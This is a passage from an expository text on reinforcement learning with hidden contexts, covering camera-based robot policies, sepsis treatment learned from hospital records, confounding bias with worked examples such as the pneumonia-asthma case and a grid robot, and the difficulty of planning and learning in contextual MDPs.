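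This affects some tasks much more than others. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy with full state information succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts at inserting a peg, while the camera-based student succeeded in 55%. On a drawer task, success fell only from 90% to 84%. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports a student success rate of 98–99% on the peg task after two changes to the teacher's training. The teacher received a cloud of measured surface points instead of exact object positions, and its rewards and starting positions no longer favoured one of several orientations that look the same to a camera. The 55% figure comes from the earlier system, so other differences between the systems may account for part of the gain.

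Other methods let the student use what it saw earlier, or remove the teacher. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm pushes objects aside to reach a target but often blocks the camera's view. The student has a memory and a forecast of how the objects will move. The student succeeded in 90% of real trials, and the teacher in 95%. On a real table, the arm had to withdraw about 17 times per trial to give the teacher its full view, so a trial took 193 seconds instead of 67. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) uses no teacher and trains the camera-based policy directly by reinforcement learning.

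### What doctors see that the data omit

Patients given the same dose of the same drug can respond differently depending on their age, sex, weight, frailty and other illnesses. These characteristics hardly change during a hospital stay, so they fit the definition of a context. They mainly affect the transitions, meaning how a patient's condition develops after a treatment.

A patient's situation and wishes can also change the reward. Hospitals usually treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, aggressively as a reversible emergency. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* that for some patients who are frail or have advanced disease, sepsis marks the natural end of life, and that care should then put comfort and dignity first. A learner rewarded only for survival would optimize for the wrong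 goal for these patients, however well it predicted their response to treatment.

The doctor at the bedside sees much of the patient's context, but the learner often does not. A hospital that shares its data may have to remove details of the patient's profile to protect confidentiality. Doctors also put many of their observations into free-text notes, which a dataset of vital signs and doses leaves out. Some information is never recorded. In a hypothetical example from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, a doctor chooses treatments based partly on early warning signs and clinical intuition that nobody writes down.

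The doctor in this example acts on the hidden information, whereas a drone without an airflow sensor can't respond to the wind until the wind has moved it. If doctors give more of a drug to patients who look worse than their test results suggest, the drug will be associated with bad outcomes in the data, even if it helps.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In a well-known case from the 1990s, treatment decisions led a model to learn a misleading rule. Researchers in the United States trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which learned readable rules, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent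 pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The rule accurately predicted what happens under the hospitals' usual practice. However, the researchers wanted to use such predictions to change that practice, and a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients who were surviving because of intensive care. A neural network had given the most accurate predictions in the project, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients. It had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and nobody could inspect it for others like it.

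In this case, unlike with a hidden context, the records showed who had asthma. The models did not account for the treatment, which depended on the asthma and affected survival. A dataset that lists treatments but omits the reasons for them can mislead in the same way. The error is then harder to catch, because a model cannot learn a rule about a reason that was never recorded, so there is no odd rule for a doctor to notice.

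### Reinforcement learning for sepsis

Sepsis treatment is the most prominent test of whether a machine can learn a treatment policy from records. Doctors repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of the vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018 Komorowski and four co-authors published the AI Clinician, which learned from about 17,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days later. The learned policy tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In separate data from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended.

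That last comparison has the same weakness as the rule about asthma. Doctors may depart from the usual dose because a patient is doing badly in some way that the data don't show. Such patients die more often whatever the dose, which makes the recommended dose look better than it is. Gottesman and colleagues asked in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) whether the learner has access to all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions. They also warned that few patients in any dataset will have received the whole series of treatments that a new policy would recommend, so an estimate of the policy's value may depend on a handful of people.

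In a 2026 article, Komorowski and colleagues return to this problem and point out that past decisions shape the outcomes in the data, which can turn a prediction into a self-fulfilling prophecy. If doctors scale back treatment because they expect a patient to die, the patient's death seems to confirm the expectation. But they also raise the possibility that the doctors had correctly recognised who was dying. The two explanations have opposite implications for treatment, and they can't be distinguished using data that omit the doctors' reasons. Komorowski and colleagues want future systems to include frailty, advance directives and patients' stated preferences, and they call for analyses of how far the results depend on uncertain assumptions. Recording more about each patient would help with the hidden context but make the data harder to share.

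Researchers have continued to learn policies from records. In a 2025 *JAMA* study, Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to work out when to start the vasopressor vasopressin. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the evidence on individualised fluid treatment as retrospective, and concludes that unsupervised use would require stronger evidence. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, with limited prospective use.

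The best-known prospective evidence in sepsis concerns alerts, which tell staff that a patient may have the condition but don't recommend doses. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of an alert system called TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This difference may partly reflect hidden context, because clinicians decided which alerts to act on quickly. They may have been slower with patients whose symptoms were confusing or whose chances were poor, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences recorded in the data. In an independent check, another widely used alert system, the Epic Sepsis Model, detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

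Researchers have tested dosing advice with actors and mannequins. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined six simulated sepsis patients and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, with safe or unsafe advice from an AI system. Such an experiment can show whether doctors notice bad advice, but not whether following good advice would save lives.

### Experiments and records

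A robot can usually find out what an action does by trying it, but trials on hardware are limited. Kumar and colleagues note that even three to five minutes of walking on rocky ground may be too much for a robot that has not learned to walk there, because its falls would damage it. The robot can instead practise in simulation, where falls do no damage, and engineers can then test the result on a real machine. Robots that learn from the logs of human operators lose part of this advantage.

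No simulator reproduces a patient with sepsis as well as a physics engine reproduces a robot arm, and doctors cannot try out doses on severely ill people just to see what happens. They can run randomised trials when they don't know which option is better, as with early fluid treatment in sepsis, where recent trials have not settled whether patients do better with more fluid or less. Such a trial compares two broad strategies, but the AI Clinician has to choose among 25 doses in each of 750 states, and those 18,750 combinations are too many to test one by one. A trial with two groups of patients could compare the complete policy with ordinary care, but someone has to work out the policy first, and doctors have to be confident enough in it to try it on patients. Both steps depend largely on records of what other doctors chose to do.

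## How a hidden context distorts estimates made from recorded decisions

A learner with a demonstrator's records can estimate the reward of an action by averaging the rewards that followed it. This naive estimate converges to $E[r|s,a]$ as the records accumulate. The learner instead needs the causal effect, $E[r|s,do(a)]$, because it will choose the action without seeing the context.

### The bias at a single state

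Take one state and leave $s$ out of the notation. Let $P(u)$ be the share of visits to this state that have context $u$, and let $P(a|u)$ be the probability that the demonstrator chooses $a$ in that context. A learner that imposes $a$ regardless of the context meets the contexts in their ordinary proportions:

$$E[r|do(a)] = \sum_u P(u)\,E[r|a,u]$$

The recorded cases of $a$ contain the contexts in different proportions, because the demonstrator chose $a$ more often in some contexts than in others. By Bayes' rule, the share of context $u$ among them is $P(a|u)P(u)/P(a)$, where $P(a)$ is the overall frequency of the action. The naive estimate is therefore

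$$E[r|a] = \sum_u \frac{P(a|u)\,P(u)}{P(a)}\,E[r|a,u]$$

Zhang and Zavlanos stop at this comparison and conclude that the two quantities generally differ. Subtracting the first from the second gives the size of the difference:

$$E[r|a] - E[r|do(a)] = \frac{\sum_u P(u)\,P(a|u)\,E[r|a,u] \;-\; P(a)\sum_u P(u)\,E[r|a,u]}{P(a)}$$

Since $P(a)$ is the average of $P(a|u)$ over contexts, the numerator is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. Hence

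$$E[r|a] - E[r|do(a)] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_u\big(P(a|u),\,E[r|a,u]\big)}{P(a)}$$

The covariance is positive if the demonstrator tends to choose $a$ in contexts where $a$ yields a high reward, and negative if it tends to choose $a$ where the reward is low. For the same covariance, dividing by $P(a)$ makes the error in the estimate larger for rarely chosen actions.

In *Deconfounding Scores*, D'Amour and Franks (2021) prove the corresponding result for the difference between two actions. The naive difference exceeds the true one by the sum of two such terms, one for each action. The sign is reversed in their proposition but correct in the appendix proof.

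Transition probabilities behave in the same way. Replacing the reward with a variable that is 1 if the next state is $s'$ and 0 otherwise gives

$$P(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,do(a)) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_u\big(P(a|s,u),\,P(s'|s,a,u)\big)}{P(a|s)}$$

These errors sum to zero over the possible next states, so a model that overstates the chance of reaching one state must understate the chance of reaching at least one other. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* calls models fitted to such data "fundamentally inconsistent", which in statistics means that their estimates don't converge to the right values even with unlimited data.

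All of this assumes that the learner will meet the same mix of contexts at the state as the demonstrator did. This assumption is safe at the start of an episode, but later the mix can depend on the agent's earlier actions, which is a separate source of error.

### The two levers with an expert's records

Suppose the records for the two-lever example come from an expert who sees the context and always pulls the lever that pays. Every recorded pull of either lever then earned 1. For lever A, both $P(a|u)$ and $E[r|a,u]$ are 1 in context A and 0 in context B, so their covariance is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. Dividing by $P(a) = \tfrac12$ gives a bias of $\tfrac12$, the difference between the naive estimate of 1 and the causal effect of $\tfrac12$.

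A learner that plans with these estimates predicts a return of 10 over the ten pulls, but any context-blind policy will yield 5 on average. Because these policies all have the same average return, the error doesn't make the learner's choice of lever any worse, but it would distort a decision about whether to play. If offered a guaranteed 7 points not to play, the learner would refuse and earn 2 points less on average than the offer.

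The expert's choices here depend entirely on the context. According to *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025), this is when the bias from a two-valued hidden variable is largest. Recording the context would not be enough to estimate every reward, because the expert never pulled A in context B and the records contain no evidence about what that pull earns. If the expert instead pulled the wrong lever a tenth of the time, the naive estimate for each lever would fall to 0.9, and the records would include some wrong pulls.

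### A good demonstrator can make an action look bad

It would be natural to guess that an expert's records always flatter the actions in them. A small example from a master's thesis by Liu (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Continuous RL under Unobservable Contextual Information*, shows otherwise. There are two equally likely contexts and two actions, with these rewards:

| | Context 0 | Context 1 | Causal effect | Naive estimate |
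|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.7 |

The expert sees the context and takes the better action 90% of the time. The better action is action 1 in context 0 and action 0 in context 1. Most records of action 0 therefore come from context 1, where both actions have high rewards, and most records of action 1 come from context 0, where both have low rewards. The covariance between an action's probability and its reward across contexts is 2 for action 0 and −1.4 for action 1. Dividing by each action's frequency of one half gives biases of 4 and −2.8. The estimated rewards are therefore 10 for action 0 and 3.7 for action 1, while the true averages are 6 and 6.5. A learner that relies on these estimates picks action 0, although action 1 has the higher average reward.

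The expert in this example chooses an action in the contexts where it earns more than the alternative, but the bias depends on whether the action's own reward is high in those contexts. Action 1 is the right choice in context 0 even though it earns only 3.

In a one-step decision, if the demonstrator did at least as well as the best context-blind policy, a learner that picks the action with the highest naive estimate will predict at least as much reward as any context-blind policy can earn. This is because the naive estimates, weighted by how often the demonstrator chose each action, average to the reward the demonstrator earned, so the highest estimate must be at least that large. Liu's expert, for example, earns 6.85 on average, and the learner predicts 10. The rule doesn't cover demonstrators who do worse than the best context-blind policy, such as the shop manager described earlier, whose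 records understate what the right fixed rule earns.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Epidemiologists speak of confounding by indication when doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. In a hypothetical example, a drug treats a condition that is severe in half of patients and mild in the rest. The doctor can see how severe each case is, but the hospital's records don't include this.

| | Severe | Mild |
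|---|---|---|
| Survival with the drug | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Survival without the drug | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Share of patients who get the drug | 90% | 10% |

The drug helps both groups. If every patient received it, average survival would be $\tfrac12(0.70) + \tfrac12(0.95) = 0.825$. If nobody did, it would be $\tfrac12(0.50)+\tfrac12(0.90) = 0.70$. But nine in ten of the treated patients are severe cases, and nine in ten of the untreated patients are mild ones, so the records show

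$$0.9(0.70) + 0.1(0.95) = 0.725 \quad\text{(treated)}$$

$$0.1(0.50) + 0.9(0.90) = 0.86 \quad\text{(untreated)}$$

The drug raises survival by 12.5 percentage points, but in the recorded decisions it appears to lower survival by 13.5. Severity raises the chance of treatment by 0.8 and lowers survival with the drug by 0.25. With two equally likely contexts, the covariance in the formula is a quarter of the product of these differences, or −0.05. Dividing it by the treatment rate of one half gives a bias of −0.10 in estimated survival with the drug. The same calculation gives a bias of +0.16 in estimated survival without it.

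Like the rule about asthma, both naive figures are accurate only while doctors keep selecting patients as before. A hospital that withheld the treatment from everyone, expecting 86% to survive, would see only 70% survive, because the untreated would now include the severe cases. Survival under current practice is 79.25%, so withholding the treatment would cause about 93 more deaths per thousand patients than the doctors' own choices, and 125 more than treating everyone.

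If the records included severity, an analyst could compare treated and untreated patients within each severity group, find gains of 20 and 5 percentage points, and average them using the true proportions of severe and mild cases. A relationship that reverses when the data are split into groups is called Simpson's paradox. Here the analyst can't split the data because the records omit severity.

### When the bias disappears

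The bias is zero if the demonstrator chooses the action equally often in every context. This holds in randomised trials, and at the start of an episode if the demonstrator cannot see the context. The bias is also zero if the action earns the same average reward in every context, even if the demonstrator's choices depend heavily on the context. D'Amour and Franks note that, among recorded variables, only information that predicts both the treatment and the outcome matters for confounding. If doctors in one ward prescribe the drug more often out of habit, and the wards don't otherwise differ, leaving the ward out of the records doesn't bias the estimate.

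With only two contexts, these are the only ways for the covariance to be zero. With three or more, it can also be zero because errors cancel. Suppose an action earns 0, 1 and 2 in three equally likely contexts, and the demonstrator chooses it with probability 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. The records underrepresent the middle context, but they overrepresent the other two equally, so the naive estimate is 1, which is the true average. An analyst who doesn't know the contexts can't check whether the errors cancel.

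If the naive estimates for all the actions at a state are too high by the same amount, their ranking is still correct, so the bias does not change the choice among them. But in a problem with several steps, a learner also uses the value of a state to decide whether to go there, so the same error may still lead it to choose the wrong route.

### More records of the same kind

The bias does not depend on the number of records, so a larger dataset only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. In the treatment example, a hundred records contain about fifty treated patients, and the usual 95% confidence interval for their survival rate runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.85, which includes the causal effect of 0.825. With a million records, the interval shrinks to between 0.724 and 0.726, far below the causal effect.

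The same problem affects opinion polls. Meng derives an identity for the error of any average taken over part of a population in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Let $R$ be 1 for the people who answered and 0 for the rest, and let $G$ be the quantity of interest. The average among those who answered differs from the population average by $\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)/E[R]$. To apply this to recorded decisions, let $R$ be 1 in the cases where the demonstrator took action $a$, and let $G$ be the reward each case would have produced under $a$. This gives the same bias formula, because the demonstrator's choices and the rewards are related only through the context.

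Meng also splits the error into three factors:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $G$, $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$. Even a tiny correlation can greatly reduce accuracy when the population is large. For a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and having one's answer recorded, so Trump voters were very slightly less likely to be in the data. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng warns that more data then makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

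A pollster can in principle eliminate the error by reaching everyone, since the second factor is zero when $f = 1$. Collecting more records of decisions doesn't eliminate it, because they add treated and untreated patients in the same proportions, so $f$ stays at $P(a)$. In the treatment example, the correlation is about −0.26 and $f$ is one half. The resulting error of 0.10 is typical of a trial that gave the drug to only 14 randomly chosen patients, and it is the same whether the hospital has ten thousand records or ten million.

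In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) classify this as a structural bias, as opposed to an error from chance or limited data. They illustrate it with two "worlds" that could have produced the same records. One world has a single context and a demonstrator that chooses at random. The other has two contexts, and the demonstrator's choices depend on which one it sees. The best action differs between the worlds. The hospital's records also fit two worlds equally well. In the one described above, treating everyone leads to survival of 0.825. In the other, all patients are alike, doctors prescribe by coin toss, and the drug cuts survival from 0.86 to 0.725. Pace and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "delphic" and note that it remains even with infinite data.

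The ambiguity can grow with the number of decisions in a sequence. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) constructs pairs of problems in which a hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step and affects the transitions. Both problems in a pair generate identical records, but the value of the same policy differs between them by $2\varepsilon H$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ reflects how strongly the demonstrator's choices depend on the hidden variable. An estimate halfway between the two values would be wrong by $\varepsilon H$ in both problems. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed $H$, and the gap approaches that maximum as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the gap small over short horizons, so it helps to know that the demonstrator's choices depended little on the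 hidden variable.

### A robot that trusts the demonstrator's records

Zhang and Zavlanos use a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid to test how the bias affects planning. Cells have coordinates $[x,y]$, with $y$ increasing upwards. The robot starts at the bottom in $[2,0]$ and can move up, right, down or left, though walls block some moves. A red goal is in the top left corner, $[0,4]$, and a green goal is in the top right, $[4,4]$. The robot loses 1 point for each ordinary move, and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the robot reaches a goal, it stays there and loses no more points.

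In the first task, moves always have their intended result, but the context affects the probability of winning a prize at each goal. Context 0 occurs in 20% of episodes and context 1 in 80%. The red goal gives a prize of 10 with probability 0.6 in context 0 and 0.1 in context 1. The green goal gives a prize of 5 with probability 0.3 in context 0 and 0.8 in context 1. The published values follow if a robot that reaches a goal without winning the prize gets −1, as for any other move. Red is then worth $0.6(10) - 0.4 = 5.6$ on average in context 0 and 0.1 in context 1, or 1.2 overall. Green is worth 0.8 in context 0 and 3.8 in context 1, or 3.2 overall, so a robot that can't see the context should normally go to green.

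The demonstrator sees the context. It takes its preferred action with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. At $[1,4]$, next to the red goal, it prefers to move left into the goal in context 0 but not in context 1. At $[3,4]$, next to the green goal, it prefers to move left, away from the goal, in context 0 and right, into it, in context 1. At $[0,3]$ and $[4,3]$, directly below the goals, it prefers to move up in both contexts. Zhang and Zavlanos calculate what unlimited records of this behaviour would contain, giving the contexts their overall frequencies at every cell. For the move left from $[1,4]$, the naive estimate is

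$$\frac{0.2(0.7)(5.6) + 0.8(0.1)(0.1)}{0.2(0.7) + 0.8(0.1)} = \frac{0.792}{0.22} = 3.6$$

which is three times the true value. Applying the same formula to all four moves into a goal gives the last column of this table.

| Move | Goal | Causal effect | Naive estimate, as published | Naive estimate, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up from [0,3] | Red | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Left from [1,4] | Red | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
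| Right from [3,4] | Green | 3.2 | 1.89 | 3.70 |
| Up from [4,3] | Green | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The estimates for the upward moves are correct because the demonstrator makes those moves equally often in both contexts. The published figure for moving right from $[3,4]$ does not follow from the demonstrator's printed policy, but it does follow if the probabilities are swapped, so that the demonstrator moves into the green goal 70% of the time in context 0 and 10% of the time in context 1. The printed policy makes more sense for an expert, since the green goal gives a much higher reward in context 1. Under the printed policy, the values estimated from the records are too high for both the green and red goals.

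Zhang and Zavlanos report that a robot planning with the naive estimates heads for red through $[1,4]$. It predicts a higher return than the best context-blind policy can earn, but its actual return is far lower than that policy's. On a six-move route, the shortest possible on a grid without walls, the five ordinary moves contribute −4.10 after discounting, and the reward on the sixth is multiplied by 0.59. The robot therefore predicts a return of −1.97 but gets −3.39, while going to green would return −2.21.

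The robot no longer makes this mistake after the correction if the routes through $[1,4]$ and $[3,4]$ are equally long. Green then has the highest naive estimate, 3.70, so the robot goes to the correct goal. It still predicts too high a value, −1.91 instead of −2.21, but loses nothing as a result. However, green's estimate is only 0.1 higher than red's, and a wall that made the route through $[3,4]$ one move longer would send the robot back to red.

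In the second task, the reward is always 10 at the red goal and 5 at the green goal, and the context affects two moves. A robot that tries to move up from $[0,2]$, on the way to red, succeeds with probability 0.7 in context 0 and 0.05 in context 1. From $[4,2]$, on the way to green, it succeeds with probability 0.4 in context 0 and 0.8 in context 1. If it fails, it slips down one cell. The demonstrator prefers to move up from $[0,2]$ only in context 0 and from $[4,2]$ only in context 1.

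| Attempted move | Result | True probability | Naive estimate, as published | Naive estimate, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up from [0,2] | Up to [0,3] | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Up from [0,2] | Down to [0,1] | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Up from [4,2] | Up to [4,3] | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Up from [4,2] | Down to [4,1] | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The published figures for $[4,2]$ are also inconsistent with the printed policy. The value of 0.55 is correct only if the demonstrator prefers moving up in context 0. Under the printed policy, the demonstrator has the opposite preference, and the value is 0.79.

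The robot again goes to red and earns much less than it predicts, which Zhang and Zavlanos attribute to the inflated estimate of its chance of getting past $[0,2]$. This time the robot would still wrongly choose red with the recomputed estimate, at least if $[0,2]$ and $[4,2]$ are equally far from the start, the robot has to pass through one of them, and it climbs back and tries again whenever it slips. Under these assumptions, the naive probabilities give an expected return of 4.76 from $[0,2]$ onwards. From $[4,2]$, the expected return is 1.65 with the published estimate and 2.84 with the recomputed one, so red looks better either way. With the true probabilities, the expected returns are −0.35 for red and 2.57 for green. All these figures treat each attempt as independent, although a context that caused the first attempt to fail is still present for the second.

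## What goes wrong when the context stays fixed through an episode

A learner that tries actions itself, without seeing the context, avoids the bias in a demonstrator's records. Zhang and Zavlanos say that such a learner could solve its problem alone, given enough trials. The context has a fixed distribution, they argue, so one can average it out and get transition and reward functions that don't contain it. An ordinary MDP remains, with transition probabilities

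$$\bar P(s'|s,a) = \sum_u \rho(u)\,P^u(s'|s,a)$$

and any standard algorithm, such as Q-learning, should solve it. The formula is right for the first step of an episode. Whether it stays right depends on how often the environment draws a new context.

### When the context can be averaged out

If the environment drew a fresh context at every step, past outcomes would carry no information about the next one, and the averaged MDP would be exact. In a contextual MDP, however, the environment usually draws the context once and keeps it. A sequence of states then has a probability proportional to the first of these expressions, not the second:

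$$\sum_u \rho(u)\prod_t P^u(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) \qquad\qquad \prod_t \sum_u \rho(u)\,P^u(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

The grid robot's attempts to climb from $[0,2]$ towards the red goal succeed with probability 0.7 in context 0 and 0.05 in context 1. Context 0 occurs in a fifth of episodes, so the first attempt succeeds with probability $0.2(0.7) + 0.8(0.05) = 0.18$. If it fails, the robot slips down a cell, climbs back, and is in the same state as before. In an ordinary MDP, its chance would again be 18%. But most failures happen in context 1, and the context hasn't changed. After one failure, the probability that the robot is in context 0 is only 0.073, so its second attempt succeeds with probability 0.098. Over three attempts, the averaged model, which uses 18% for every attempt, predicts at least one success in 45% of episodes, while the true figure is 31%.

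The mix of contexts at a state also depends on the policy. If robots try once from $[0,2]$ and then give up, 78% of those that reach the next cell, $[0,3]$, are in context 0. If they keep trying until they succeed, all of them eventually reach $[0,3]$, and only 20% of them are in context 0. So if the context also affected moves from $[0,3]$, no single set of transition probabilities would be right for both policies.

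Averaging over contexts is harmless if the agent gets evidence about the context only after its last decision. In Zhang and Zavlanos's first task, the context affects only the reward for reaching a goal. The robot learns something about the context when it reaches a goal, but it has no decisions left, so the averaged MDP gives the correct value of every policy.

### Correct averages, wrong plan

A small addition to the second task shows that averaging can also change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot starts at $[0,2]$ and can call for help from any cell, which loses it 2 points and ends the episode. As before, each ordinary move loses it 1 point, the red goal gives 10, and the discount factor is 0.9.

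| Policy | Value in the averaged model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Call for help at once | −2 | −2 |
| Try once, then call for help | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Keep trying | −0.35 | −3.55 |

For a robot that keeps trying, the value in a context with success probability $p$ satisfies

$$V = -1 + 0.9\big[10p + (1-p)(-1 + 0.9V)\big]$$

The solution is 6.64 in context 0 and −6.10 in context 1, which average to −3.55. Solving the equation with the averaged model's $p = 0.18$ gives −0.35 instead, because that model has no episodes in which the robot's chance stays at 5% throughout.

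A robot that plans with the averaged model keeps trying, and it earns 2.69 points less per episode than if it tried once and then called for help. The better policy moves up at $[0,2]$ and calls at $[0,1]$, which doesn't require observing the context, so the loss comes from bias rather than from the context being hidden.

More experience does not reliably correct the plan. Robots that keep trying need $0.2/0.7 + 0.8/0.05 = 16.3$ attempts on average, and 98% of all their attempts occur in context 1, so only 6.1% of the attempts in their logs succeed. At that rate, even a single attempt appears to be worth −2.14, so a robot that replans from these logs will call for help at once. It then tries to climb only occasionally, to explore, and calls for help when it slips. These isolated attempts succeed about 18% of the time, and if the robot replans from the latest batch alone, it goes back to persisting.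 It never settles on trying once, because each batch makes some other policy look better.

### What Q-learning estimates

Q-learning has the same difficulty if its table has entries for states and actions but not for histories. Suppose the learner gathers data in a fixed way, and let $w(u|s,a)$ be the share of context $u$ among the occasions on which it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The corrections to the table then average to zero when

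$$Q(s,a) = \sum_u w(u|s,a)\Big[R^u(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^u(s'|s,a)\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

This is Bellman's equation for an MDP that doesn't exist. Its weights $w$ come from the learner's own behaviour, so exploring differently changes the answer. The table also has only one entry for each next state, although robots that arrive there by different routes may face different mixes of contexts.

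A learner can confound its own data. If its choices depend on earlier outcomes in the episode, they depend indirectly on the context. In the two-lever example, the agent with memory starts with a random lever and switches if the first pull gives no reward. In context A, it pulls lever A 9.5 times on average and gets a reward each time. In context B, it pulls lever A 0.5 times on average and gets nothing. The average reward for lever A in its log is $9.5/10 = 0.95$, but the causal effect is 0.5. A second learner that used this log without the order of the pulls would overestimate each lever's effect nearly as much as if an expert had produced the data.

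*Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (Jin, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. In its example, a website picks advertisements for users whose mood it can't observe. The hidden state changes over time, but the agent's choices don't affect it. A standard algorithm keeps an average reward for each option, and each average settles at a mix of the option's rewards in the hidden states visited. The algorithm may then choose an option that is mediocre in every state.

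### Updating beliefs about the context

In principle, the agent can remedy this by basing its decisions on both the state and the belief $b(u)$, the probability of each context given the episode so far. After each step, it can update the belief by multiplying each context's probability by the probability of the latest outcome under that context, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Odds are easiest to work with when there are two contexts. The robot's odds of context 0 start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A failure at $[0,2]$ has probability 0.3 in context 0 and 0.95 in context 1, so each failure there multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.95, or about 0.316. The table below shows the results after several failures.

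| Failures so far at [0,2] | Probability of context 0 | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.055 |

A success multiplies the odds of context 0 by 14, so one success after one failure raises its probability to 0.53. The effect of an outcome on these odds also depends on where it happens. At $[4,2]$, on the way to the green goal, failure is three times as likely in context 0 as in context 1, so one failure there raises the probability of context 0 from 0.20 to 0.43.

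Ren and colleagues extend the update to contexts that change during an episode. If $T(u'|u)$ is the probability that context $u$ gives way to $u'$, then

$$b_{t+1}(u') \propto P^{u'}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\sum_u T(u'|u)\,b_t(u)$$

They prove that an optimal policy still needs only the current state and this belief. The formula also covers the two cases discussed so far. If the context never changes, the sum equals the old belief. If the environment redraws the context at every step, then $T(u'|u) = \rho(u')$, the sum is always $\rho(u')$, and the past has no influence, so averaging works. Between these cases, when the context changes slowly, old evidence about it gradually loses its value.

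### Why planning is hard

Even an agent that knows all the probabilities may be unable to compute the best policy. Its belief can take infinitely many values, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. According to Kwon and colleagues, Steimle and colleagues proved that finding an optimal history-dependent policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

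Restricting the search to context-blind policies makes the problem easier, but it remains NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. The policy behind the $1/M$ guarantee described earlier is easier to find, since it only requires solving the MDP for each of the $M$ contexts separately. With two equally likely contexts, a guarantee of half the best history-dependent return may be acceptable, but with twenty the guarantee falls to 5% of that return.

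Approximate planners usually work on a finite set of beliefs. If each probability must be a multiple of 0.01, there are 101 possible beliefs over two contexts and about 4.6 million over five. The running time Kwon and colleagues give for one such planner is exponential in the number of contexts but only proportional to the number of states, actions and steps. The method is therefore practical when there are only a few contexts, even if the episodes are long.

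### A password hidden by the other contexts

Learning can be much harder than planning, because the agent must also discover how each context behaves. Kwon and colleagues proved this in 2021 with a problem that resembles guessing a password.

An episode has $M$ steps, and there are $M$ equally likely contexts. The password is a sequence of $M$ actions. Entering it gives a reward of 1 in context 1, and nothing gives a reward in any other context. At each step before the last, the episode either continues or reaches a dead end. In context 1, wrong actions lead to the dead end, so a learner could normally find the password one action at a time by noting which actions let the episode continue.

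The other contexts hide this clue. For each step before the last, a different context reverses context 1's rule at that step, so the right action stops the episode and a wrong one lets it continue. Before that step, the episode continues in this context whatever the agent does, and afterwards the context behaves like context 1. With two contexts, for example, the right first action stops the episode in context 2 and any wrong one stops it in context 1, so half of all episodes continue either way. With $M$ contexts, the episode stops in exactly one of the remaining contexts at every step, whichever action the agent takes, so all wrong action sequences produce identical observations.

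The learner therefore has to try complete action sequences until one earns a reward. With ten actions and five contexts, there are 100,000 sequences. If the learner could see the context, it would need at most about ten tries per step in context 1, or roughly 50 episodes in that context and 250 overall.

Kwon and colleagues then replace each state with a small tree of states, which increases the number of effective choices at each step to about $SA/M$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. They also make the rewards noisy. Some problems with $M$ contexts consequently require at least on the order of

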